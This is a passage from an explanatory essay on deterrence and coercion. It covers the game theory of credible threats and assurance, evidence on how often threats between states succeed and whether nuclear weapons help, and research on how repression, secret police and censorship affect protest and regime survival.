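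Punishment doesn't always increase cooperation, even in these games. For *Antisocial Punishment across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran them in 16 cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished those who had contributed generously, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. Punishing generous players was more common in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) found that a mild penalty raised contributions much more when the players had voted for it than when the experimenter imposed it. The vote may have made the penalty seem legitimate, or players may have taken it as a sign that others intended to cooperate.

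Cases where policing suddenly stopped are harder to interpret. Street crime rose sharply after the Germans arrested the Danish police in 1944. When Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969, robbers raided banks and crowds looted shops, though the disorder began partly with a violent protest by taxi drivers. *What Happens When the Police Go on Strike?* (Aziani, 2022) found that homicides increased during a strike in the Brazilian state of Ceará, but *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) found no consistent increase in reported crime during strikes in 11 American cities. Supervisors and other forces often kept some patrols going in such strikes, and a police department on strike may record fewer of the crimes that occur.

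A partial withdrawal of policing can have a different result. For several weeks from December 2014, New York's police made far fewer arrests and issued far fewer summonses for minor offences, but still answered emergency calls. Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017), in *Evidence that Curtailing Proactive Policing Can Reduce Major Crime*, found that reports of major crime fell, though some victims may have stopped reporting crimes because they were angry with the police. Even so, the contrast with Montreal fits the distinction between absolute and marginal deterrence, because New Yorkers could still expect the police to come if someone robbed a bank.

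Some people are held back mainly by the police, and a few of them can do a great deal of damage in a day. But most people in Montreal did not loot during the police strike, although they probably could have done so safely. The strike was too short to show whether they would still hold back after years of watching others steal unpunished. The public-goods experiments suggest that they might not, since players who began by cooperating gave less once they saw others giving nothing.

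## When a threat is believed and when giving in is worthwhile

Few who make threats will punish at their own expense as readily as the players in the public-goods experiments did. Courts largely avoid this reluctance because they punish by routine. A judge who sends a burglar to prison follows the law and doesn't pay for the cell. But once the target has refused, a government that threatened war or a blackmailer who threatened to publish a photograph has to decide whether to carry out the threat, even though doing so may now only leave them worse off.

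In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that countries sometimes bluff, but they also make threats sincerely and change their minds when the time comes to act. Nobody thought Churchill had to recalculate whether Britain should defend its own beaches. Going to war over Germany's attack on Poland was a different kind of decision, because Britain could have stayed out.

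### Solving the game backwards

Suppose a threatener would gain 30 if the target met its demand, and the target would lose 20. If the target refuses, the threatener can inflict a loss of 100 on it, but would lose 10 by doing so. For now, assume the target is sure it won't be harmed if it complies.

| Outcome | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | +30 | −20 |
| Target refuses, threatener punishes | −10 | −100 |
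| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last decision. Once the target has refused, the threatener can punish and lose 10 or back down and lose nothing, so it backs down. The target can work this out in advance. It would lose 20 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. Raising the threatened harm from 100 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the target doesn't expect to suffer it.

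The result changes if the threatener would also lose something by backing down. A threatener that would lose 15 by backing down, perhaps through public humiliation, prefers to punish and lose 10. The target now expects to lose 100 by refusing, so it complies, and the threatener avoids both losses.

A threat is credible if the threatener would rather punish than back down, even if punishing would hurt it more than the target. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, rejects the common assumption that the target must suffer more. Suppose the threatener would lose 150 by punishing and 200 by backing down, while the target would lose only 100 if punished. The threatener would still carry out the punishment, because backing down would leave it worse off.

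### Making a threat believable

A threatener who expects many similar encounters can gain from punishing now if later targets hear about it. Suppose that after one punishment every later target complies, and after one failure to punish every later target refuses. If d is the chance that each encounter is followed by another, the threatener can expect d / (1 − d) more encounters, each worth 30. Punishing at a cost of 10 is worthwhile if

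30 × d / (1 − d) > 10

which is true whenever d is above 0.25. A reputation can therefore sustain a threat that would be empty in a single encounter.

This reasoning fails if everyone knows which encounter is the last. The threatener has no reason to punish the last target, so the last target will refuse to give in, regardless of what happened before. Punishing the second-last target then gains nothing either, and the same argument applies to every earlier target. Reputation works better when nobody knows when the encounters will end, or when targets suspect that the threatener enjoys revenge.

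A threatener can also hand the decision to someone who won't relent. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist makes explosives for anarchists. The London police leave him alone because he carries explosives on his body and they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. A calmer man with the same explosives would be easier to arrest, because the police would be less likely to believe he would set them off.

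Like a fanatic, a device that punishes automatically can make a threat believable. It removes the option of backing down, so the target in the game faces a certain loss of 100 if it refuses. But the target has to know about the device before deciding, and the threatener must be unable to switch it off. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins only if the other driver sees it in time, and if both do it they crash. An automatic device may also misread what the target did and punish it even though it complied.

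Some punishments would be so terrible for both sides that nobody would choose to carry them out. Schelling suggested threatening a shared risk of disaster instead. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war. A sensible government wouldn't start one over a demand worth 30, but it might move troops to a tense border, where each week brings a 2.5 per cent chance that a clash gets out of control. Each side's expected loss is then 25 a week. The target would rather give up 20 than face another week of this, and the threatener can accept a week of danger if it expects to gain 30 at the end. Strategists call this brinkmanship. But the target may also hold out, hoping the threatener will lose its nerve first.

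### The target's side of the calculation

All these methods make harm more likely if the target refuses. The target also has to consider what will happen if it complies. Let H be the harm, D the cost of complying, q the chance of harm after refusal and a the chance of harm after compliance. Refusing costs the target qH on average, while complying costs D + aH. The target does better by complying if

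(q − a)H > D

Suppose a target faces a threatened harm of 100, would lose 20 by complying, and has a 0.5 chance of being harmed if it refuses. If the chance of harm after complying is 0.1, complying reduces the expected harm by (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 40. This is more than the 20 lost, so the target complies. If that chance is 0.35, complying reduces the expected harm by only 15, so the target refuses. The threat is equally severe and believable in both cases, but in the second, complying reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

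Severity can sometimes make up for weak assurance. With a at 0.35, doubling the harm to 200 raises the left side to 30, and the target complies. But if harm is as likely after compliance as after refusal, the left side is zero and no threat is severe enough. Doubling the harm can also fail if the military build-up it requires makes the target think an attack is more likely even if it complies. If a rises to 0.45, the left side is only 10, even with a harm of 200.

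Schelling made the same point in words in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he wrote that pain has "to appear contingent on his behavior", meaning the behavior of the person threatened. A gunman who says "One more step and I shoot" must also convey that he won't shoot if the other person stops.

Assurance is usually easier in deterrence than in compellence. A state that deters an invasion is not yet doing any harm and only has to carry on as before. A state that imposes sanctions to compel a change has to lift them if the target complies, and the target may doubt that it will.

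Complying with a threat can also lead to later losses. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it lost its border fortifications along with the territory, which left it less able to resist the next demand.

### Why targets doubt the assurance

Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the steps that make a threat more credible tend to weaken the assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. An army on the border, for example, can attack a country that has complied as easily as one that has refused. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma.

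A reputation for toughness can have the same drawback. In 1975 Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, to discourage others from taking hostages. Such strikes might well frighten future hostage-takers, but they also suggest that releasing hostages won't protect the captors.

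Threateners often make several demands at once, which can give a target less reason to meet just one of them. In the 1970s and 1980s foreign governments pressed South Africa both to give up nuclear weapons and to end apartheid. According to Pauly, its leaders expected economic sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons, so they saw little to gain from conceding on the weapons alone. A new dispute can also put at risk what a target gained by conceding. In September 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. Before Iran had used any of the money, Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States then pressed Qatar, which held the money, to freeze it again.

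Even someone who sincerely promises to spare those who give in may be unable to prevent the punishment. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed to let the British garrison of Fort William Henry retreat. His Native American allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles to fight for plunder, did not accept the terms and attacked the retreating column.

A concession can also reveal something that leads to more punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons and let in inspectors, but generally admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew. A full confession might have ended the suspicion or confirmed it. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In the formula's terms, he thought q and a were about equal.

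Pauly partly credits better assurance for the 2003 deal in which Libya gave up its nuclear programme. Britain and the United States privately showed Libyan officials how much they already knew about Libya's secret nuclear purchases, so admitting to them would reveal little. The invasion of Iraq that year had made the American threat more believable, but Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, responded by asking for more assurance. Eight years after the deal, American and British air power helped overthrow him.

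These cases are a good argument that assurance matters, but they depend on a historian's judgment of how an assurance looked to a foreign leader. Iran partly scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 even though nobody had tried to assure it. Pauly attributes this to the severe and believable threat that followed the invasion of Iraq. The formula allows for this, because a large enough harm can outweigh a small difference between q and a.

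An experiment can vary threats and assurances separately. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked 1,028 Americans to imagine that China was demanding US recognition of its claim to disputed islands administered by Japan. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the region, and others read that the United States did. Respondents also read either that China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or that it had later demanded more concessions.

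Chinese superiority made people about 0.4 points more confident, on a five-point scale, that China would carry out its threat, but about 0.2 points less confident that it would leave US forces alone if the United States gave in. A record of keeping agreements made people about 0.3 points more confident that China would leave US forces alone in that case, without weakening the threat, and about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

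In this experiment, the extra power still helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra power could instead hurt a state whose threats people already believe. The respondents had nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about how people reason than about what governments would do.

### How often threats between states succeed

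*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded a material change from another state, such as withdrawing troops, and threatened to use force if it refused. It excludes threats between states already at war. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. American threats seem to succeed less often, at rates of 18 to 31 per cent in the counts that Pauly cites.

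The table shows how often the target complied in full when the threatening state had a given feature and when it did not.

| Feature of the threatening state | Full compliance with the feature | Full compliance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% | 59.6% |
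| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 18.2% | 45.8% |

Shows of force fit the theory well, since moving troops costs money and can make backing down embarrassing. But states may mobilise mainly when they care most about the demand, so their determination could account for some of the difference. The figures show no sign that public threats by elected leaders are more believable than other leaders' threats. This is a problem for the popular argument that elected leaders' threats should be more believable because voters would punish them for backing down.

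The low success rate of stronger states is harder to explain. They may have trouble assuring their targets, as Pauly, and Cebul and colleagues, argue. Sechser suggests that a target facing a powerful state has more reason to resist, because giving in could invite further demands. Weak states may also make threats only when they have a good chance of success, while strong states can risk threats that are less likely to work. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the table.

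### Whether nuclear weapons help

Threats made by nuclear-armed states help test whether severity alone makes a threat work. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann analysed the same threats in *Standoffs*, a book chapter, with a stricter definition of success. The target had to meet every demand before the threatening state used any force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20 per cent of cases and other states in 32 per cent. After accounting for differences such as conventional military power and what was at stake, the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make threats less effective, but there was no sign that they helped.

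Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this mainly by what a state would lose by carrying out the threat. A state can't capture a city intact with a nuclear bomb, and using one to win a border dispute would bring international isolation and might drive other countries to build bombs. In 1979, for instance, the United States could not get Iran to release the American embassy hostages, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons and Iran had none. Nuclear threats should be more believable when a state's survival is in danger, which happens more often when it is defending itself.

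Brinkmanship might make threats credible, but leaders seem reluctant to give up control. Nuclear-armed states made shows of force in 78 per cent of cases and other states in 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Beardsley and Asal reached the opposite conclusion. They found that nuclear-armed states tend to win crises more often, and argued that the weapons help even when nobody mentions them. However, about 85 per cent of the international crises in the database they used contain no coercive threat, according to an analysis that *Standoffs* cites. For example, the database counts a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets. This is a serious problem for measuring whether explicit threats succeed. It is less damaging to the claim that nuclear weapons have influence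 even when nobody mentions them, because a list of explicit threats would miss that influence.

*Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) takes a middle position. It found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, and it argues that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help in some crises. The *Standoffs* data include only ten successes by nuclear-armed states, so it is difficult to establish in which crises this advantage helps.

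### The successes that nobody can count

An invasion that never happens leaves no event to record. Sechser notes that some of the most important deterrent threats, such as the threat to fight back against an invader, work without anyone stating them. Researchers who study deterrence between states therefore tend to start with crises, in which someone has already made a challenge, and so leave out the cases where deterrence worked best.

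The omission can even make stronger threats look weaker. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, showed that deterrent threats made after a challenge tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. Suppose 100 potential attackers face a defender who obviously cares about the territory, and another 100 face one who seems not to. Each defender makes an explicit threat only after a challenge.

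| | Defender obviously cares | Defender seems not to care |
|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Never make a challenge | 90 | 40 |
| Make a challenge and receive a threat | 10 | 60 |
| Back down after the threat | 2 | 30 |
| Success rate of recorded threats | 20% | 50% |
| Total who do not attack | 92 | 70 |

The first defender prevents more attacks but has the worse record. The ten who challenge it already expected it to fight and were willing to take the risk, so they learn little from an explicit threat. The second defender's threat surprises its challengers, and half of them back down. The clearance rate can make an effective police force look bad for the same reason.

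Compellent threats are selected in a similar way. A small country that knows what its powerful neighbour wants may give way before the neighbour demands anything. The neighbour then makes explicit threats mainly to countries that have not given way, which are the ones most likely to refuse. That would make the 41 per cent in Sechser's data an underestimate of how often the power to hurt gets results. But governments may also make no threat when they expect a refusal, which would make the recorded success rate too high.

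Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for signs that this kind of selection had hidden the benefits of nuclear weapons. If nuclear-armed states made threats only in the hardest cases, a larger share of their threats should have involved demands about territory or leadership, which targets are especially reluctant to concede. Such demands made up 51 per cent of their threats, compared with 72 per cent for other states. A statistical model that estimated both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave much the same results as before. These checks make it less likely that nuclear-armed states were simply choosing harder cases, but they can't detect concessions that governments made quietly and for reasons they never recorded.

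## How repression affects protest

Repression is a state's use of violence, arrest, surveillance or bans against its opponents. It is usually meant both to stop current protesters and to frighten everyone else into staying at home. A dictator who wants to prevent protests has to deter millions of people at once, each of whom cares about what the others will do, whereas a government that threatens another government has a single target that gives one response.

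Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, noted that some studies had found that repression reduced dissent (anything from strikes and marches to armed attacks), while others had found that repression increased it. He thought both could be right, because an opposition group can choose its tactics. If the government punishes peaceful marches more harshly, the group will march less but use more violence. Similarly, a robber who faces the same sentence for robbery and murder has less reason to spare a witness. In Lichbach's model, total dissent falls when the government is consistent in how it represses and makes concessions, and rises when it is inconsistent.

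Later researchers have suggested other reasons why the same threat might empty a square one year and fill it the next.

### Safety in numbers

If the police in a city can arrest 500 people in a night, a protester has an 83 per cent chance of arrest in a crowd of 600 but a 1 per cent chance in a crowd of 50,000. Burglars rarely protect one another in this way, because there are seldom more of them in one place than the police can arrest.

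If the police can arrest 500 people and everyone in the city will accept a 10 per cent risk of arrest, a protest needs 5,000 people to sustain itself. A crowd of 4,000 will shrink, because each person faces a 12.5 per cent risk and everyone who leaves raises the risk for the rest. A crowd of 6,000 will grow, because the risk is already below 10 per cent and falls as more people join. The same people with the same grievances may therefore hold a large protest or none at all. If the police double their capacity, a protest needs 10,000 people, which may stop it from getting started. But in a crowd of 50,000, the same increase only raises the risk from 1 to 2 per cent.

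When protesters are unlikely to be punished, a ruler can try to compensate by making the punishment harsher, since a 1 per cent chance of death is far worse than a 1 per cent chance of a night in a cell. The police may also identify protesters afterwards and arrest them over several weeks, in which case a large crowd gives less protection than it seems to.

People differ in the risk they will accept. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) represents this with a threshold for each person, the proportion of a group that has to join a riot before that person will. Radicals have low thresholds because they expect to gain a lot from rioting and lose little from an arrest, while respectable citizens have high ones. Instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone.

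Suppose each of ten people will join a protest once a certain number of others are already in the street. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the first goes out alone, the second joins the first, the third joins those two, and eventually all ten are protesting. The table shows how small changes affect the outcome.

| Change to the group | People who end up in the street |
|---|---|
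| None | 10 |
| The second person needs to see 2 others instead of 1 | 1 |
| Police arrest the instigator beforehand | 0 |
| Police arrest the person with a threshold of 5 beforehand | 5 |
| Police arrest the person with a threshold of 9 beforehand | 9 |
| The second person needs 2 others, but police beat the lone protester and anger lowers everyone else's threshold by one | 10 |

In the second row, one person is slightly more cautious than in the first, and the protest is a tenth of the size. An observer who judged the two groups by their turnout would think the first was in revolt and the second almost content. The next three rows show why police who know exactly whom to arrest can prevent a protest with very few arrests. In the last row, a single beating brings out everyone who had stayed home out of caution.

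### Hidden discontent

The police usually can't see anyone's threshold. Where it is dangerous to criticise the government, people pretend to support it, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Ho (2020), in *Optimal (Non-)Repression Under Preference Falsification*, turns Kuran's idea into a simple model. Let R be the share of the public that a person expects to side openly with the regime, O the share she expects to side with the opposition, and d the discomfort of living a lie. Each camp rewards its supporters in proportion to its expected size, so someone who privately opposes the regime will pretend to support it if

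R − O > d

Suppose that d is 0.4 and that everyone expects 80 per cent of the public to side with the regime and 20 per cent with the opposition. The gap is 0.6, which is larger than d, so every private opponent pretends to support the regime. If a surprising protest shifts those expectations to 65 and 35 per cent, the gap falls to 0.3, which is below d, and they all stop pretending at once. Their opinions of the regime haven't changed, only their expectations about which side other people will take.

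Protests can also change what people think of the regime. According to Ho's summary of work by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, protests inform people with moderate views or little interest in politics about what kind of government they have. If turnout is unexpectedly large, some of these people join the next protest, which informs still more people. Economists call this an information cascade.

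Harsh repression can make a protest more convincing evidence of discontent. Suppose that one discontented person in ten will march when the worst likely penalty is a fine, but only one in a hundred will march when the police may shoot. A march of 1,000 people then suggests that there are 10,000 discontented people in the first case and 100,000 in the second. This fits a paradox that Ho takes from earlier work, that protests are rarer under harsh repression but bystanders are more likely to join those that occur. Concessions are also risky for the ruler, since they can look like weakness and encourage more protest.

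### When obedience brings no safety

Citizens, like governments, have a reason to give in to a threat only if doing so makes them safer. Suppose soldiers sweep through a district and detain 25 per cent of the young men who joined a protest and 20 per cent of those who stayed at home. Staying at home reduces a man's risk of detention by only 5 percentage points. If better-informed police detained 25 per cent of the protesters and 1 per cent of the others, staying at home would reduce his risk by 24 points, and the police would make far fewer arrests.

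On this reasoning, indiscriminate violence should be a poor deterrent however much of it a government uses. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, disagrees, at least for armed conflicts. Both sides in a civil war can harm civilians who stay neutral, so neutrality may be the most dangerous choice. If civilians care mainly about survival, they will join whichever side is safer. The government can be the safer side even if it kills more innocent people than the rebels do, as long as it kills or captures rebel supporters faster than the rebels can replace them.

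A badly informed government needs much more violence to reach that point. In Zhukov's example, three of every four bullets fired by one side hit an enemy supporter, compared with one of every four fired by the other. The second side has to fire three times as many bullets to do the same damage, and many of those that miss enemy supporters will hit bystanders. If the government can't or won't use that much force, its violence only drives people towards the rebels.

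To test this, Zhukov counted violent acts by Russian forces and by rebels in each of Chechnya's 14 districts each month from May 2000 to March 2012. He estimated how many rebel attacks followed a month with a given number of government operations, which included arrests as well as shelling and air strikes. One of his models fitted a smooth curve to the data, and the other allowed a sudden break.

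| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks the next month, smooth curve | Rebel attacks the next month, model with a break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 26 |
| 250 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 20 |

In both models, rebel violence rose after moderate repression and fell after extreme repression. The evidence for the rise is much stronger, because the average district had only 17 government operations a month and very few months were extreme enough to show what happens beyond the turning point. In the model with a break, that point is at 187 operations. The model predicts 297 rebel attacks just before it, although no district recorded more than 64 in a month. A fall in attacks in one district could also mean that the rebels had moved to another, or that most of them were dead.

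Zhukov found the same rise and fall in opposition violence in 60 to 96 per cent of the 71 countries he examined next, depending on the data source and the model. In 2 to 12 per cent of countries, more repression was followed by more opposition violence at every level. He suggests that repression often looks counterproductive because governments seldom use enough of it to reach the turning point. This is not a case for more repression, since reaching that point can require mass murder, and a government that wins this way has to keep its apparatus of repression in place afterwards.

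### Secret police

Good information lets a regime punish its opponents and leave others alone, and the main job of a secret police force is to gather it. Romania's Securitate had 450,000 informers by 1989. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) compared levels of protest with and without secret police in 111 non-democratic countries between 1962 and 2010. To count as secret police, an agency had to pursue political opponents, answer directly to the ruler, keep its members and operations secret, specialise in political surveillance, and use methods such as torture or indefinite detention.

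Choulis and colleagues measured protest with an index that combines eight existing datasets. Their main analysis compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in history and culture, and also adjusted for worldwide changes such as the end of the Cold War. Having secret police lowered the index by 0.27. The index has no natural unit, but they note that this drop is larger than the one in South Africa after the first multiparty elections in 1994, when a huge popular movement had got what it wanted.

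The result held up in several other versions of the analysis, although it was less precise when the comparison was limited to years within a single regime's rule. Secret police reduce protest both by frightening people and by arresting those who would have organised it, which is a form of incapacitation. The index can't separate these two effects, so the result includes both.

Studies within single countries have found the opposite. Choulis and colleagues cite research that found communities in communist Poland were more likely to protest if they were exposed to secret police officers, and research that found political imprisonment in East Germany led to more protests. These results may be compatible with Choulis and colleagues' own. Everyone in communist Poland knew that the secret police existed, so comparing Polish communities shows the effect of more contact with them, not the effect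 of having them at all. As with ordinary police, the marginal effect can differ from the absolute one, so more contact with secret police may increase protest even if their existence reduces it.

Zhukov's results also suggest that information can replace violence. In his smooth-curve models, the typical turning point for governments with many secret police agencies was 5.7 standard deviations above their average monthly level of repression, compared with 11.5 for other governments. (A standard deviation measures how much the level usually varies.) Both would be large escalations, and governments with many agencies may differ in other ways.

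### What people see and hear

A regime can deter people from protesting only if they know that it punishes protesters, but learning about the punishment may also outrage them. Pop-Eleches and Way (2021), in *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent*, argue that the outcome depends on who reports the punishment. A government that controls the news can portray the protesters as criminals who deserved it.

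In 2009, the Moldovan authorities repressed protests over an election. In a survey that interviewed the same people before and after, the effect of repression depended on access to independent television, which only some parts of the country could receive. Where people had access, repression led them to reject the government's account and support opposition candidates, and made them slightly more willing to protest. Where they didn't, repression increased support for the ruling party and made people less willing to protest.

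Viewers of independent television presumably saw more of the violence, and they became more critical. This suggests that people with and without independent television differed in what they believed about the protests, and not only in how afraid they were to tell an interviewer what they thought. The areas where they lived may also have differed in other ways that affected their reaction, such as how urban they were. But Pop-Eleches and Way found a similar pattern in surveys from 134 countries between 2004 and 2016, so a peculiarity of Moldovan geography is a less likely explanation.

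In *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, LeBas and Young (2023) followed people's reactions more closely, using a survey in Zimbabwe. They interviewed city residents at home around the time of the July 2018 election, then called them over WhatsApp in five more rounds. Few people had expected the government's crackdown on protests after the election. The study compared how views changed among people who had witnessed repression near home and among those who hadn't.

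Opposition supporters and people without a party became more willing to protest after witnessing repression, even though they also thought protest had become riskier. The simple theory of deterrence predicts the opposite. The higher perceived risk mattered less than other changes, apparently in their emotions and their ties to their own side. Supporters of the ruling party hardly reacted. Images and videos on social media also had little effect, so repression in one's own neighbourhood may matter more than repression seen online.

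Witnessing a protest also made people who did not support the regime more willing to join one. In this case they seem to have updated their beliefs, as one would expect from Kuran's and Lohmann's arguments. But LeBas and Young cite a study in which potential protesters were more likely to turn out when they learned that the crowd would be smaller than they had thought, perhaps because each then felt more needed.

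The Zimbabwean study measured what people said they were willing to do, and someone who is furious in an interview may still stay home on the day of a protest. The repression was mostly intimidation, arrests and beatings, which are mild compared with the worst that states have done. LeBas and Young therefore consider their results consistent with the idea that extreme violence deters protest.

### Bans and violence together

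Most regimes use several kinds of repression at once. Restrictions, such as bans on meetings, make it hard for people to organise but don't stop them from noticing and copying one another. Violence makes protest more dangerous but often provokes more of it. *Does Repression Prevent Successful Campaigns?* (Tanneberg, 2020) tested whether each makes up for the other's weakness, using 50 mass campaigns and 112 authoritarian regimes between 1977 and 2001.

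The combination worked better, but only at preventing campaigns from starting. Once a campaign was under way, restrictions made no difference to whether it succeeded. Violence made success less likely, but it also provoked more resistance before and during campaigns. Tanneberg concludes that repression can defeat a movement and still lead to more resistance later. These findings are suggestive at best, because they are based on only 50 campaigns.

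Crowd size is a plausible reason why the timing of repression matters. A ban on meetings can keep a group of 600 from growing to 5,000, but it is hard to enforce against 50,000 people who are already in the street.

Dornschneider-Elkink and Edmonds (2022), in *Does Non-violent Repression Have Stronger Dampening Effects than State Violence?*, are more optimistic about how well restrictions work for a ruler during a protest. They built a computer simulation from interviews with Egyptian and Moroccan dissidents and used it to compare state violence, blocked streets, curfews and cuts to Facebook. All four could reduce protest in the short run, but blocking streets and imposing curfews reduced it most. Violence could increase protest in its early stages, and it had the strongest tendency to cause more protest later. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions that emotions drive protest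 and spread from person to person. The simulation also measured how many people were in the street, whereas Tanneberg asked whether the movement won, and a curfew could empty the streets for a week without defeating the movement.

### The protests that never happened

Studies that begin once a protest has started leave out the protests that the threat of repression prevented. Repression can therefore keep nearly everyone off the streets and still seem to fail in most of the cases researchers see. Studies of deterrence that begin with an international crisis have the same problem.

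Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, describe two reasons a protest may never happen. The state may prevent it with curfews, surveillance or the arrest of leaders, which leaves a record of repression without protest. People may also expect punishment and decide not to try, which leaves no record of either. A country with no recorded protest or repression could therefore have a contented population or a terrified one. The groups that protest anyway are unusually determined, so their reaction to repression reveals little about how everyone else would react.

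Tanneberg found signs of the same problem in the data on campaigns. Regimes that faced at least one campaign were much more violent than those that faced none. Violence may provoke campaigns, or the reverse, but either way the regimes in studies of campaigns are not typical.

Ritter and Conrad used rainfall to look for evidence of protests that never happened. They reasoned that rain keeps some protesters at home but doesn't change the orders police receive, so it can serve as a natural experiment. Their data covered African provinces day by day from 1990 to 2012, with millions of observations. The same two researchers later published corrected figures as Ritter and Monroe (2024). In these, each additional protest raised their measure of repression by 0.27 in democracies but had almost no effect (0.002) in non-democracies, which are more likely to repress in advance.

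The researchers had predicted this. When a determined group protests despite preventive repression, the government knows that repression has already failed once, so it may repress more or make concessions. But there are other possible explanations, such as a censored press reporting fewer arrests. The corrected figures also raise a doubt about the method. Rain was associated with slightly fewer protests in African non-democracies, but slightly more in African democracies and in the United States, where the researchers ran the same test. If rain works by keeping people at home, it should have reduced protest everywhere.

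The study measures how protest affects repression, so it can't show how many protests fear prevented. The comparison of countries with and without secret police gives better evidence of this because it includes years with little or no protest. That may be one reason it finds that repression reduces protest, while studies that follow people through a crackdown often find that repression increases it.

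### Predicting when fear gives way

Fear seems to deter protest best before a crowd has formed, when the police can find the few people who would go first, the government controls the news, and people who keep quiet are left in peace. It is more likely to fail once a crowd is too large for the state to punish, or when people see violence against neighbours whom they don't regard as criminals. Zhukov's work suggests that enough violence can deter people again, but there is little evidence about the most extreme levels of violence, and the evidence comes from wars.

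These tendencies help predict which countries will have less protest over the years, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular protest will grow. In the group of ten, one person's caution determined whether one person protested or all ten did, and no survey could measure the caution of millions that precisely. People also have most reason to lie to interviewers where repression is harshest. If Kuran is right, protests in dictatorships will continue to surprise observers, even with better polling, as long as honest answers are dangerous.

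The ruler, too, has to guess how the public feels. In Ho's model, a dictator who knew would use less repression than one who didn't, and would do better. An overconfident dictator may ignore a small protest until it is too large to stop, while a nervous one may attack it and turn bystanders into opponents. Rulers also have to guess whether the police will obey the order to make those 500 arrests.

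## Regimes that fell despite harsh repression, and regimes that survived

Dictators have long had reason to fear a coup by the men who carry out their orders. In the 1960s and 1970s, about half of the autocrats who lost power lost it in a coup, according to *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2014). By the early 2010s that share had fallen below 10 per cent. The share who fell to revolts, which include strikes and riots as well as mass protests, rose from 4 to 12 per cent after the Cold War. It reached one in four between 2010 and 2012, but those three years include the Arab uprisings and are too few to establish a trend. Other autocrats died in office, lost elections or wars, or agreed to step down.

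A regime can outlive its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the rules, written or unwritten, about who can lead a country and who influences policy. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime. After Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's circle, took over. When a regime collapsed, another autocracy followed more than half the time, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 45 per cent of revolts led to democracy, compared with 10 per cent of successful coups.

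*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. Coups by soldiers or others ended more of them than anything else. Wars between states mattered most around the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War. Uprisings came in waves, with peaks around 1848 and in the 1920s, so their recent increase has precedents.

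### How often mass campaigns succeed

In 2006 the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan set out to count how often mass movements win. Under their rules, described in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), a campaign had to involve at least 1,000 people and seek to overthrow a regime, not just reform it. It counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. Chenoweth's later count, in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), covers 628 campaigns since 1900, including campaigns for independence. The table shows the results of the 565 that had ended by 2019.

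| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |
| Success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

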